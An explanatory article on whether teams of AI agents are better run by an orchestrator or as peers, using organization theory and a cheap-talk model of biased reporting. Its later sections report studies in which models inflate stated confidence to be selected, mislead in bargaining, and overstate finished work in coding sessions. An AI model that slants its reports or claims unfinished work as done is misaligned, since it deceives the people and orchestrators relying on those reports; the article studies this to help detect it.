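# Orchestrator or Peer-to-Peer: Choosing How Teams of AI Agents Are Coordinated, with Help from Organization Theory

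## The choice: one agent, an orchestrator or a team of peers

Software developers who give one job to several AI agents have to decide how the agents will work together. A central agent can collect what the others find and make the decisions, or the agents can message one another and each decide its own part. Large firms face much the same choice between a headquarters and self-governing divisions, and economists and business historians were debating it decades before language models existed.

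### Agents, tokens and context windows

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. A developer gives the model a task and some tools, such as a web search, a file editor and a way to run code. The model picks a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it finishes the task. A chatbot asked about a bug gives one answer, whereas an agent may open twenty files, change three, run the tests, read the errors and try something else.

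All of this accumulates as text. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. The instructions, every earlier step and every file the agent has opened share this space. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a system with a 200,000-token window. The software cut off anything beyond that, so the lead agent saved its plan to a separate memory before the search began.

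An agent can run into trouble well before its context window is full. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-support agent that looks up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history to the window, and they stay there while the agent reasons about the fault. If a separate agent does the lookup and returns a summary, the support agent takes in only 50 to 100 tokens. These figures illustrate the mechanism, and Anthropic does not present them as measurements.

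That separate agent is called a subagent. It does one part of a larger job and sees only part of the information. Subagents keep irrelevant text out of a context window, and they help when the relevant text alone is too much for one window. They can also work in parallel. When Anthropic's research system had to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a lone agent that searched one company after another failed, while a team that split the list succeeded. Anthropic also recommends splitting the work when an agent has too many tools to choose among, often 20 or more. Sometimes the agents have to be separate because they have different owners. A buyer and a supplier, for example, won't merge their agents to save tokens.

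### The baseline

When a designer has the choice, a single agent is the baseline that a team has to outperform. In Anthropic's 2025 data, an agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team of agents about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. That is near the bottom of the range of 3 to 10 times that Anthropic gives for teams against single agents on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens go to giving several agents the same background, sending messages, and writing summaries to hand over. Anthropic reports seeing developers spend months on an elaborate team, only to find that better instructions to a single agent worked as well.

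A single agent also has an advantage that a team can't get however large its budget. Everything it has learned is in one history, so it never has to explain anything to another agent. Agents in a team must compress what they know into messages, and they lose information in doing so. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "coordination tax". The paper counts a system as a single agent if one model instance runs one sequence of steps, however many tools it uses and however often it reviews its own work. When it compares a single agent with a team, it gives both the same total number of steps, since otherwise the team may win only because it did more work.

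### A server and a client

Suppose two subagents each build half of an application. One builds the server, which stores the data and sends it out, and the other builds the client, the program on a user's phone that displays the data.

Suppose the server's database stores each date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and converting dates on each request would slow the server down. The client's calendar accepts dates only as text, in the form 2026-10-07. The server subagent knows about the database from reading its code, and the client subagent knows about the calendar from reading its documentation, but neither has read what the other read. Economists call this kind of knowledge local information.

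The server subagent now has to choose a data format to send, and the client subagent has to choose one to expect. If each picks the format that suits it best, the client gets 1791331200 where it expected a date written as text, and the user sees an empty calendar. Fitting a decision to local conditions is called adaptation, and fitting decisions to one another is called coordination. Here they conflict, because numbers suit the server and text suits the client. Either format is better than a mismatch if both subagents use it. Which format is better depends on how much work the conversion takes at each end, and neither subagent knows this for both ends.

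Anthropic suggests avoiding this problem by agreeing on the interface in advance, so that the two halves can proceed in parallel. This is good advice, but whoever writes the agreement needs to know about both the database and the calendar to write it well. Constraints also tend to surface halfway through the work, after the agreement is in place. It therefore matters who holds the decision right, meaning the authority to settle a particular choice, and who has to tell whom what before the holder uses it.

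### Four arrangements

With one agent, the problem hardly arises. The agent reads the database code and the calendar's documentation, sees that their formats clash and picks one. It needs room in its context window for both halves of the job, and it builds them one after the other.

An orchestrator is a central agent that divides the job, instructs the subagents, receives their reports and decides. The server subagent reports that conversion is slow, the client subagent reports that the calendar needs text, and the orchestrator chooses a format and tells both. The subagents never talk to each other. The team has one agent that knows both facts, provided that both reach it. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a team reviewing code, in which the security subagent finds a flaw in the login system that matters to the subagent studying the architecture. The orchestrator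 has to receive the finding, notice the connection and pass it on. After a few such relays, important details have often been lost. Kim and colleagues list design questions that an orchestrator leaves open, including whether it may override a subagent and when it should stop asking for more.

In a peer-to-peer team, the agents message each other directly and each decides its own part, with no central agent. For example, the server subagent tells the client subagent that dates will come as numbers, the client subagent objects or adds a conversion, and each then writes its own code. In Kim and colleagues' version, all the agents instead discuss in rounds until they reach a consensus. In economists' models, each party usually still makes its own decision after the discussion. If the agents fail to agree, a team that needs consensus has no answer yet, while a team whose agents decide separately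 has two different answers. Peers can also coordinate through a common file or database that all of them read and write. Anthropic warns that such agents may investigate the same lead twice, or keep answering one another's notes and using tokens until something stops them.

A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its subagents may also message one another. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes such a team in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A lead session starts several teammates. Each has its own context window and a mailbox for messages from the others, and they claim work from a shared task list. Anthropic lists changes that span the client, the server and the tests among the strongest uses. But it still calls the feature experimental, leaves it off by default, and recommends a single session or ordinary subagents for work with many dependencies.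 Claude Code's ordinary subagents can also message each other if the main agent gave them names, so the distinction between an orchestrator's team and a hybrid is less clear in practice.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Who decides | Model calls (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Nobody | The agent | k |
| Orchestrator with subagents | The orchestrator with each subagent | The orchestrator | r × n × k |
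| Peer-to-peer team | Every agent with every other | Each agent for its own part, or all by consensus | d × n × k |
| Hybrid team | The orchestrator with each subagent, and subagents with one another | The orchestrator, except on what it leaves to the subagents | r × n × k, plus the peer messages |

The counts follow Kim and colleagues, where k is the largest number of steps one agent may take, n is the number of subagents, r is the number of rounds in which the orchestrator gives instructions and collects reports, and d is the number of rounds of discussion among peers. With two subagents, ten steps each and two rounds, a team makes about forty calls to the model, against ten for a lone agent. The formulas for an orchestrator and for peers have the same form, so at this level of detail neither uses fewer calls. They differ in who reads what. Kim and colleagues also test a team whose members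 never communicate, while a program joins their outputs together. If such a team built the server and the client, their formats would match only by luck.

### The same choice in a society and in a firm

The classic account of this problem is *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Hayek (1945). Hayek argued that the facts needed to work out the best use of resources are scattered among separate people, in pieces that often contradict each other. If one mind had them all, the problem would be a matter of pure logic. A society can try to put all the knowledge in the hands of one authority, or it can give individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans to those of others. The choice between an orchestrator and peers is the same, with subagents in place of individuals.

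Hayek favoured the individuals because summaries lose knowledge of passing circumstances, such as an idle machine or surplus stock. Statistics for a central planner have to lump unlike things together, which removes differences that may matter to a particular decision. He therefore wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". He also saw that this person needs to learn surprisingly little. When tin grows scarce, its users need to know that they should economize, and they can learn this from the price without knowing the cause. Likewise, the client subagent needs to know that dates will arrive as numbers, but it doesn't need the history of the database.

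Hayek's argument may carry over only partly, because he was writing about whole economies, and a pair of subagents has no prices to guide it. A second difference favours the orchestrator. A shipper can't hand over everything he knows about half-empty steamers, but a subagent's entire record is text, which an orchestrator could in principle read in full if it weren't too long. For Hayek, the loss came from the nature of the knowledge, but in a team of agents much of it comes from the size of the context window, which developers can enlarge.

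Within firms, the debate has been between hierarchy and committees. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that a company with many units gets the benefits of coordinating them only through a hierarchy of managers. Without one, he held, it is a "federation of autonomous offices", which may save a little on information and transaction costs but can't raise productivity. Alfred Sloan, who headed General Motors for many years, left his division managers in charge of their own operations and set up committees where they could talk. His General Technical Committee of 1923 brought together engineers from across the company. It had no authority over any single division's problems, and Sloan described it as something like a seminar, where the usual result was that information passed from one member to all.

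Chandler and Sloan disagreed less than this suggests. In a study of GM's strategy between 1909 and 1940, Haslam and Maielli note that Chandler also described the company as decentralized but coordinated, and that Sloan's committees worked alongside financial controls. In agent terms, GM combined an orchestrator with peer-to-peer coordination.

Freeland went through GM's internal memos for *The Struggle for Control of the Modern Corporation* and found that the company had departed from the textbook structure soon after adopting it. In that structure, headquarters plans and the divisions operate. But for most of Sloan's time as chief executive, division managers were represented on the bodies that set policy and allocated money, although Sloan's autobiography (Chandler was a research assistant on it) played this down. GM finally shut the division managers out of planning in 1958, and its long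 decline came afterwards. Freeland's explanation is that managers who had no say stopped consenting to be governed.

Designers of agents should borrow from this with care. GM also faced competition from Volkswagen, the Corvair scandal and the 1973 oil embargo, so the timing proves little by itself, and it isn't clear what consent would mean for a subagent whose instructions the designer can rewrite. Still, in GM's best decades the people with local information took part in the decisions that depended on it.

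Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, set out to reconcile Chandler with Sloan. Their example is a multinational that could save money by selling one product design everywhere, but that design would suit each region's customers less well. The regional managers know the local tastes. They can report to a headquarters that decides for all of them, or talk to each other and decide for themselves. Either way their messages are cheap talk, meaning that the managers can say anything without penalty, the messages bind nobody, and the listener can't check them. The firm can't commit in advance to how it will use the information it receives; it can only settle who holds which decision rights. In the paper's formal model, which makes these assumptions, self-governing divisions can do better than a headquarters even when mismatches between their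 decisions are very costly.

### What changes the answer

Three things affect the choice of how to coordinate a team of agents: whether the subagents' interests diverge, how much fits in each agent's context window, and how much overhead communication adds. A designer does best to examine them in that order.

The agents' interests come first because they determine how far a message can be trusted. Suppose the developer scores the server subagent only on the speed of the server. It then has a reason to exaggerate how much converting dates would slow the server down, and neither a larger context window nor another round of messages would remove that reason. If both subagents work for the success of the whole application, their reports may be incomplete but they won't be slanted. Team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in 1972, covers this second case. It assumes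 that everybody wants the same result and studies only the difficulty of passing on and processing information. Engineering advice also tends to assume a shared goal. Anthropic's guidance on running Claude Code sessions in parallel, for instance, recommends considering who coordinates the work, whether the workers need to talk, and whether they edit the same files. That is probably enough for sessions that one person starts on one project, but it would not be enough for the buyer's agent and the supplier's.

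Once the designer knows that the reports are honest, or how far to discount them, they can ask whether reports are needed at all. If one context window can hold the server, the client and the work on both, a single agent can do the job without any reports. If not, the next question is whether the subagents' reports can be short enough to fit in the orchestrator's window and still include the awkward fact about the calendar.

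Communication overhead comes last because the designer can't judge it until they know which messages the team needs. They can then compare the tokens and time a message takes with the work of repairing the mismatch if it is never sent. Early in the project, a wrong date format may take one line to fix. Once fifty screens of the client depend on it, fixing it would take more work than a long exchange of messages would have.

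## When subagents favour their own part: what the theory of the firm predicts

Alonso and colleagues model a headquarters and divisions whose managers have a reason to slant their reports, like a server subagent scored only on the server's speed. We can use their formulas to work out how much the slant hurts the team's performance, and whether it does more harm when subagents report to an orchestrator or when they talk to each other. In the model, a greater need for two decisions to match strengthens the case for one party making both only if the subagents strongly favour their own parts. If they favour them mildly, a team of peers does slightly better however much the decisions need to match.

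### Two decisions and two kinds of loss

The decisions in the model are quantities, so the choice between dates as numbers and dates as text doesn't fit it well. A better example from the same interface is how many calendar entries the server sends to the phone in one response. Suppose the usual number is 200. The server subagent builds the server to send 200 + d₁ entries, and the client subagent builds the client to take 200 + d₂, so d₁ = 20 means the server sends 220.

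The number that suits the database best is θ₁, and the number that suits the phone's memory best is θ₂. Each is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 below the usual figure to 100 above it, and neither gives any clue to the other. Only the server subagent knows θ₁ and only the client subagent knows θ₂. The two halves of the application then have these payoffs:

server's payoff = −(d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

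client's payoff = −(d₂ − θ₂)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

The loss from poor adaptation grows with the square of the gap between a half's decision and its own local conditions. The loss from poor coordination, which both halves suffer, grows with the square of the gap between the two decisions. Doubling either gap therefore quadruples the loss from it. The need for coordination, δ, is the weight on the coordination loss. At δ = 0 the halves are independent, and at δ = 1 each half loses as much from a mismatch of ten entries as from missing its own best figure by ten.

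The own-task bias, λ, is the weight each subagent puts on the payoff from its own half of the task. The server subagent maximizes λ times the server's payoff plus (1 − λ) times the client's, and the client subagent does the reverse. At λ = 1/2, each subagent weights the two payoffs equally. A developer who scores each subagent only on its own half sets λ = 1. The orchestrator maximizes the sum of the two payoffs but does not know θ₁ or θ₂.

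The designer assigns the decision rights before anyone knows the local conditions. Each subagent then learns its own conditions, and the two simultaneously send one message each, either to the orchestrator or to each other. Whoever holds the decision rights then decides. An orchestrator sets d₁ to a weighted average of its estimates of θ₁ and θ₂, with a weight of (1 + 2δ)/(1 + 4δ) on θ₁, and does the same for d₂ with the weights reversed. At δ = 1, each decision puts 60% of the weight on that subagent's own conditions and 40% on the other's. A server subagent that decides for itself sets d₁ to a weighted average of θ₁ and the d₂ it expects, with weights in the ratio λ to δ.

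### Why each subagent exaggerates

In the most biased case, λ = 1. Suppose that δ = 1 too, and that the usual 200 entries suit the phone, so θ₂ = 0, while the database works best with 220, so θ₁ = 20. An orchestrator that has both facts sets d₁ = 12 and d₂ = 8. The server and the client each lose 8² + 4² = 80.

If the server subagent claims 30 and the orchestrator believes it, the orchestrator sets d₁ = 18 and d₂ = 12. The server's loss falls to 2² + 6² = 40, half of what it was, while the client's rises to 12² + 6² = 180. The total loss is 220 instead of 160. Claiming 30 is the server subagent's best choice, because a higher claim would add more loss from the mismatch than it would save through a better fit with the database.

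In general, a subagent that reports to an orchestrator does best if the orchestrator believes its conditions are (1 + b_C) times what they are, where

b_C = (2λ − 1)δ/(λ + δ)

In the example b_C is 1/2, which turns 20 into 30. At λ = 1/2 it is zero and honesty pays.

Between peers the temptation is stronger. If the server subagent honestly tells the client subagent 20, the client subagent moves only a third of the way, to 6.7. The server subagent then settles on 13.3, and each half loses about 89. If it claims 60 instead, and the client subagent believes it, the client subagent expects the server to end up at 40 and moves to 20 to meet it. The server subagent then picks 20 as well. It has perfect adaptation and perfect coordination at no loss at all, and the client loses 400. The formula for peers is

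b_D = (2λ − 1)(λ + δ)/(λ(1 − λ) + δ)

which equals 2 in this case, four times the value for the orchestrator. The difference comes from whose interests the listener serves. An orchestrator cares about both halves, so its aims lie closer to the server subagent's than the client subagent's do. For any λ above 1/2, reports to an orchestrator therefore contain more information than messages between peers.

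### What a listener can still learn

A sensible orchestrator would not take the claims of 30 or 60 at face value. If it discounts every report by a third, the server subagent can raise its claim by half to compensate, and precise figures soon carry no information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much an informed party with its own interests can communicate to a decision-maker. The sender in effect reveals only the interval in which the truth lies, and the listener can learn more when the two parties' preferences are closer.

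Alonso and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, and the example shows why. With λ = 1 and δ = 1, the messages that a server subagent can credibly send to the orchestrator divide the range above the usual figure at about 27, 7, 2 and so on, in ever smaller steps towards zero. The range below is divided in the same way. The orchestrator assumes the midpoint of whichever range it is told, which is about 63 for "between 27 and 100" and 17 for "between 7 and 27". A server subagent whose true figure is on the border, at 26.8, would like the orchestrator to believe one and a half times that, about 40. Since 17 and 63 are equally far from 40, it gains nothing by choosing one message over the other. Subagents with a figure above the border do better with the higher message and those below it with the lower one, so both messages are believable.

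The intervals get wider further from zero because the temptation grows with the size of the deviation. Each interval is longer than its inner neighbour by 4b times the border between them, where b is b_C or b_D. Between peers, with b = 2, the outermost interval runs from 10 to 100. A server subagent with a true figure of 20 can tell the orchestrator "between 7 and 27", but it can tell the client subagent only "between 10 and 100", so the client subagent assumes the midpoint, 55.

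The information loss is the share of the original uncertainty, measured as variance, that remains after the message. For either kind of message it is

S = b/(3 + 4b)

The loss S is 0.10 when b = 1/2 and about 0.18 when b = 2. As b grows, S approaches but never exceeds 1/4, its value when the listener learns only whether the figure is above or below the usual one. These are best-case losses, because Alonso and colleagues assume that the firm settles on the most informative equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which no party gains by departing alone), which also gives the highest total payoff. The model has other equilibria with fewer intervals and less information.

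### When the need for coordination grows

As δ rises, reports to an orchestrator get worse and messages between peers get better. The cause is how far each listener gives way.

An orchestrator that gave no weight to matching would set d₁ to whatever the server subagent reported. At δ = 1, the orchestrator gives the server's conditions a weight of 60%, and this falls towards 50% as δ grows, because the orchestrator puts more weight on keeping the two decisions close together. The server subagent also gives weight to matching, but less than the orchestrator does, because the orchestrator counts the damage a mismatch does to both halves. The subagent therefore expects a compromise too far from its own best figure, which gives it more reason to exaggerate in its report.

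Between peers, the weight that the client subagent gives to the server's conditions is δ/(λ + 2δ). At δ close to zero the client subagent ignores what it hears. As δ grows, it moves further to meet the server, because a mismatch also damages the client, and the weight rises towards half. The server subagent then has less to gain from an inflated claim. With λ held at 0.75, the formulas give these information losses:

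| Need for coordination (δ) | Loss in reports to an orchestrator | Loss in messages between peers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.166 |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.103 |
| Without limit | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The orchestrator starts with a large advantage but loses it when matching the two decisions is all that counts. Both structures then set both decisions to the average of the two reported figures, so a subagent has the same reason to exaggerate to an orchestrator as to a peer.

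### Adding up the losses

Better information doesn't necessarily make the orchestrator the better choice, because the orchestrator also needs that information more. A server subagent that decides for itself knows θ₁ exactly and needs the message only to predict what the client will do, while an orchestrator depends on messages for everything.

Expected payoffs are proportional to the total uncertainty about the two local conditions, that is, to the sum of their variances. With that sum set to 1, the payoff with an orchestrator is

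−(A_C + (1 − A_C)·S_C), with A_C = 2δ/(1 + 4δ)

A_C is the loss that remains even with perfect information, because two decisions can't both suit different conditions and match each other. At δ = 1 it is 0.400. An orchestrator that learned nothing would choose the usual figure for both halves and lose 1, so full information would reduce its loss by 0.6. An orchestrator with imperfect information forfeits a share S_C of that reduction.

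The payoff for a team of peers is

−(A_D + B_D·S_D), with A_D = 2δ(λ² + δ)/(λ + 2δ)² and B_D = δ²(4λ³ + 6λ²δ + 2δ² − λ²)/((λ + δ)²(λ + 2δ)²)

A_D is what peers would lose if each knew the other's conditions perfectly. It is larger than A_C whenever λ is above 1/2, because each peer gives too much weight to its own half. B_D is the loss caused by lost information. At δ = 1, it is between about 0.27 and 0.31 for the biases below, roughly half the orchestrator's 0.6.

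The figures below come from setting δ = 1 in these formulas. With perfect information and unbiased decisions, the payoff would be −0.400, and the cost columns show how far each structure falls below that.

| Own-task bias (λ) | Orchestrator: cost of lost information | Orchestrator: payoff | Peers: cost of biased decisions | Peers: cost of lost information | Peers: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
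| 0.6 | 0.0214 | −0.4214 | 0.0024 | 0.0172 | −0.4196 |
| 0.75 | 0.0414 | −0.4414 | 0.0132 | 0.0348 | −0.4480 |
| 1 | 0.0600 | −0.4600 | 0.0444 | 0.0556 | −0.5000 |

The peers do slightly better at λ = 0.6 and the orchestrator does at 0.75, with the switch near λ = 0.66. The peers lose less from missing information than the orchestrator in every row, but their losses from biased decisions start from almost nothing and grow faster. A small bias shifts a decision only a little from the best one, and because the model squares that shift, the resulting loss is smaller still. The damage to communication grows roughly in proportion to the bias from the start. A mild bias therefore harms reports more than decisions, which favours leaving the decision with whoever has the information.

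The two structures also fail in different ways. At λ = 0.75, the orchestrator's decisions match each other well but suit local conditions badly. Its loss is 0.074 from poor coordination and 0.367 from poor adaptation, compared with 0.176 and 0.272 for the peers. Alonso and colleagues prove that, for every λ and δ in the model, an orchestrator coordinates at least as well as peers and adapts no better than they do.

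All these gaps are small compared with the loss of 0.400 that occurs under every structure. At λ = 0.6 the choice of structure changes the loss by 0.0018, less than half of one percent of that amount, and even at λ = 1 it changes the loss by only 0.04. Reducing the bias helps more. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.6 would cut the loss by about 0.08 in a team of peers and 0.04 in a team with an orchestrator, and the choice between the two would then hardly matter.

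### Where the balance tips

An orchestrator does better than peers only when both the subagents' bias (λ) and the need for coordination (δ) are large enough. If λ is above 1/2 but below 17/28, about 0.61, peers do better at any δ above zero. If δ is below about 0.19, peers do better at any bias, even λ = 1. The bias above which an orchestrator does better falls as coordination becomes more important, from 1 at δ ≈ 0.19 to 0.66 at δ = 1, and it approaches 17/28 as δ grows without limit.

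When the halves need little coordination, an orchestrator still has to rely on reports to fit each decision to its conditions, so it gets the decisions slightly wrong. Peers fit their own decisions to their own conditions and lose only a little when those decisions occasionally don't match.

The result for large δ is surprising, but it matters less in practice. At λ = 0.6 and δ = 10 the peers still do better, but by less than 0.0001. At λ = 0.75 the orchestrator does better, by about 0.007 at δ = 1 but only 0.003 at δ = 10. The gap between the two structures shrinks towards zero as coordination becomes more important, so the theorem is a stronger argument against the rule that coordination requires a centre than for removing one. The structures also tie at λ = 1/2, where no agent has a reason to mislead another and both reach the best possible payoff. If the subagents share a goal, the model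 gives no reason to prefer either structure, and the choice depends on factors it leaves out, such as limits on how much each agent can read and write.

Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) had reached a related conclusion for a single decision that required no coordination. Someone who lacks information does better to let a biased expert decide than to ask the expert for a report, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the uninformed person's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the outcome worse for that person unless the conflict is extreme.

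### What the result depends on

The threshold of 17/28 comes from a model with two units of equal size, equal needs for coordination, quadratic losses and one round of simultaneous messages. More rounds can convey more information, even when only one party has information to share. When Alonso and colleagues wrote, nobody had worked out the best way to structure an exchange with several rounds, even for the simplest example in Crawford and Sobel's paper.

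The model also assumes that headquarters can't check the reports it receives (the orchestrator can't look at the database itself) or commit in advance to a rule for using them. If it could commit, it could choose a rule under which divisions did best by reporting honestly. Economists who study that case, with no limits on communication, find that central decisions are always at least as good as decentralized ones. The model's case for peers therefore depends on headquarters using reports as it sees fit, and on the divisions knowing this. AI subagents and their orchestrators may or may not be in that position.

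The result also depends on the subagents deciding at the same time. Suppose instead that the server subagent hears one message from the client subagent and finishes its half before the client subagent starts. Alonso and colleagues find that this tends to favour the orchestrator, even though the client subagent no longer has to guess what the server will look like. The server subagent sticks closer to its own best figure because it knows that the client will have to adjust. The client subagent expects this and exaggerates more in its one message. With decisions in sequence, an orchestrator beats the peers at any bias above 1/2 once coordination matters enough, so the fixed threshold disappears. For any given need for coordination, though, peers still do better if their bias is small enough. The case for peers is stronger when the subagent that moves first also has more of the private information.

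Few real jobs split into equal halves. Rantakari (2008), in *Governing Adaptation*, studied a similar model, developed independently, in which one division may be larger than the other, face more uncertainty or depend more on their decisions matching. He added two lopsided arrangements, in which headquarters takes over only one division's decision or one division manager makes both decisions. When the divisions differ enough, one of these arrangements beats both full centralization and full decentralization.

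If one manager is to make both decisions, Rantakari finds that it should be the one who cares less about coordination. A single manager will make the two decisions match in any case, but they will fit the other division's conditions less well, so the authority should go to the division where a good fit is worth most. Suppose the client is a plain web page that can handle almost any number of entries as long as it gets the number it expects, while the database is slow at anything but 220. The server subagent can then set both numbers without a report from the client subagent, and the page loses little.

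Peers with unequal needs may also ignore each other's messages. Rantakari shows that if a match matters much more to the sender than to the receiver, the receiver can do better by ignoring the message. Taking it into account would lead the receiver to give way, and the sender, knowing this, would move even further towards its own ideal. Arve and Honryo (2025), in *Delegation in Teams*, ask which member of a team of informed agents should have authority over a decision. The others will share more with a member whose preferences are close to theirs, but the designer has to weigh that against how much that member's own bias would distort the decision.

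### Evidence from firms

Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that if firms could set λ to 1/2, they would always do so and the structure would stop mattering. Firms can't, because they also need managers to put effort into their own divisions, and pay that depends on a division's results encourages that effort. The model takes the bias as given and the same under both structures. If pay were part of the design, Alonso and colleagues expect that lowering the bias would help decentralized firms more than centralized ones. The payoffs at δ = 1 fit this, since the peers gain twice as much as the orchestrator when λ falls from 1 to 0.6.

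Their informal evidence comes from firms that decentralized and changed pay at the same time. Before 1918, General Motors gave its division managers contracts for a fixed share of their own division's profits. Sloan wrote that a manager could act against the company's interests to raise the division's profits. The later Bonus Plan rewarded people for what they contributed to both their division and the company, and Sloan thought it mattered almost as much to decentralization as the committees did. In the early 1990s, the exploration arm of British Petroleum split into almost 50 semi-autonomous business units, whose heads at first focused mainly on their own results. The company set up peer groups where the heads could exchange information, and it began to promote people partly for helping other units. Managers who ran their own unit brilliantly but did little for the others could stay, but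 their careers tended to stall.

These cases fit the model, but each firm changed its pay and its channels of communication together, so we can't tell from them how much either contributed. Rantakari finds a different kind of support in Freeland's history of General Motors, which he reads as the story of a company whose need for coordination kept changing. In the 1920s the divisions served separate segments of the market and had much autonomy. During the Depression, customers wanted low prices and shared parts kept costs down, so headquarters took more control. War production gave the divisions different products to make, and they regained control. Afterwards headquarters centralized again to cut costs, but by the 1960s this was reducing quality and adaptability.

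Statistical evidence is thinner. In 2008 Alonso and colleagues knew of no econometric study that had tested their predictions. Rantakari cites three studies from 2003 and 2004 in which organizations delegate less when their units depend more on one another. This fits both the model's prediction for strongly biased managers and the intuition that coordination requires central control. To distinguish these explanations, a study would also have to measure how much managers' rewards depend on their own division. Unlike the intuition, the model predicts that a greater need for coordination should not lead firms to centralize decisions when those rewards are balanced.

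## Checking whether the subagents' interests diverge

Economists can rarely measure how far a manager favours his own division. The developer of a team of AI agents can measure this kind of bias more easily, because the developer writes the subagents' instructions, can log their every step, and can test how they choose in invented cases. In the model of Alonso and colleagues, the choice between an orchestrator and peers depends on the own-task bias λ, so that is the quantity to measure.

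### Where the bias comes from

Sometimes the subagents have different owners, like the buyer's and the supplier's agents, and each should expect the other to hold things back. More often the developer creates the bias by accident, with a prompt that names only the subtask. If the whole prompt is to make the server as fast as possible, the server subagent has no reason to limit the load on the phone. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists this among six ways a team can fail even when one organisation configures every agent. Each agent pursues a sensible objective, but the combined result is bad for the organisation.

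Training can build the bias into the model itself, since a model rewarded for one side's results may go on favouring that side under any prompt. Many models also tend to report unfinished work as finished. This differs slightly from λ, because a server subagent that falsely claims to be done makes its own part look better without asking the client to give way. The orchestrator still decides on wrong information.

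| Source of the bias | What to look for in reports | What to look for in logs |
|---|---|---|
| Different owners | Missing figures that would weaken the owner's position, extreme opening demands | Often nothing, because the other owner keeps the logs |
| A prompt that names only the subtask | Constraints stated as absolute and without numbers, no mention of costs to other parts | The subagent never opened the other half's files, or opened them and ignored them |
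| Training rewards tied to the subtask | Possibly nothing, since the wording can stay ordinary | Choices that favour its own part under many different prompts |
| A habit of overstating success | "Complete" or "fixed" with no evidence attached | No test run, file read or measurement that matches the claim |

A subagent can show some of these signs because it lacks information. If nobody told the server subagent how little memory the phone has, the number of entries it picks will look selfish. To distinguish ignorance from bias, the developer can give it the client's constraints and ask it to decide again. If its choice changes, it lacked information; otherwise it is probably biased.

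### What models do with private information

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a case close to a team with an orchestrator. Six agents each had a candidate answer to a web-search question, and a coordinator would use only the two answers with the highest stated confidence. The researchers fixed the answers and the evidence first, then asked the same models for their confidence under different payoffs. When the payoff rewarded only being selected, stated confidence was 0.218 higher than under a neutral request, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of the agents eligible to cross the cutoff did so.

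*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) also tests Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model directly. An AI model saw a number between 0 and 1 and could send one message to a receiver, which then picked a number. The receiver's payoff was highest if it picked the true number, and the sender's was highest if the receiver picked the true number plus a bias. In theory, a sender with a bias of 0.12 can credibly say only which of two ranges the number lies in.

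The eight models in the test simply added the bias to the true number, so at a bias of 0.12 they reported 0.40 as 0.52. With no bias, they reported the number exactly. On a scale where 1 means full disclosure, their messages at a bias of 0.12 scored about 0.82, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. Prompting them to be honest or to maximize their own payoff made little difference.

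A receiver that has compared earlier messages with the truth can subtract the 0.12 and recover the number, but an orchestrator that keeps no record of past reports would have taken 0.52 at face value. The receiver in this experiment was a statistical procedure that did the subtraction, so the sender would have gained nothing by being vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that the result therefore doesn't show what models would do when vagueness would help them. The strongest model seems able to be vague, since it named a correct range in 84 to 99% of its messages when the prompt gave the number of ranges in the equilibrium.

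Models mislead more readily when they bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle with copies of themselves over goods such as a kilogram of rice. Each model ran 320 trials of up to six rounds, and in some trials only one side knew the other's limit price. Another language model rated the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful against its own interest). The averages were between 1.0 and 1.3, close to "misleading but technically true". For example, one seller with a limit of $1.29 offered $1.95 as a fair price.

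This did not help the informed side. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, buyers who didn't know the seller's limit got 70% of the gains from the trade, compared with 52% when both sides knew everything. *PieArena* (2026), which covers a larger set of negotiations, found the opposite pattern, though only as a correlation. In 3,270 runs, telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with a share about 3 percentage points larger.

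Training on one side's results made things worse when Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for its own share of the gains. A trained buyer pushed the price down by 45% of the available gains, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. A trained seller's score fell by as much as 0.72, and under one training method the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the buyer traded at a loss. The trained agents' messages stayed bland while their offers changed, so a developer should look at what subagents choose as well as how they write.

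In all these experiments, the selfish payoff was either explicit or built in by training. They are good evidence that a subagent scored only on the server's speed would slant its reports, but weak evidence about how a subagent that works for the whole application would behave.

### Claims of finished work

Models overstate their success even without any such reward. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' own records. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. They also collected 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated success. One agent said it had made sure that missing database tables would exist, but its code discarded every instruction to create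 them. The user found out when the same errors appeared again.

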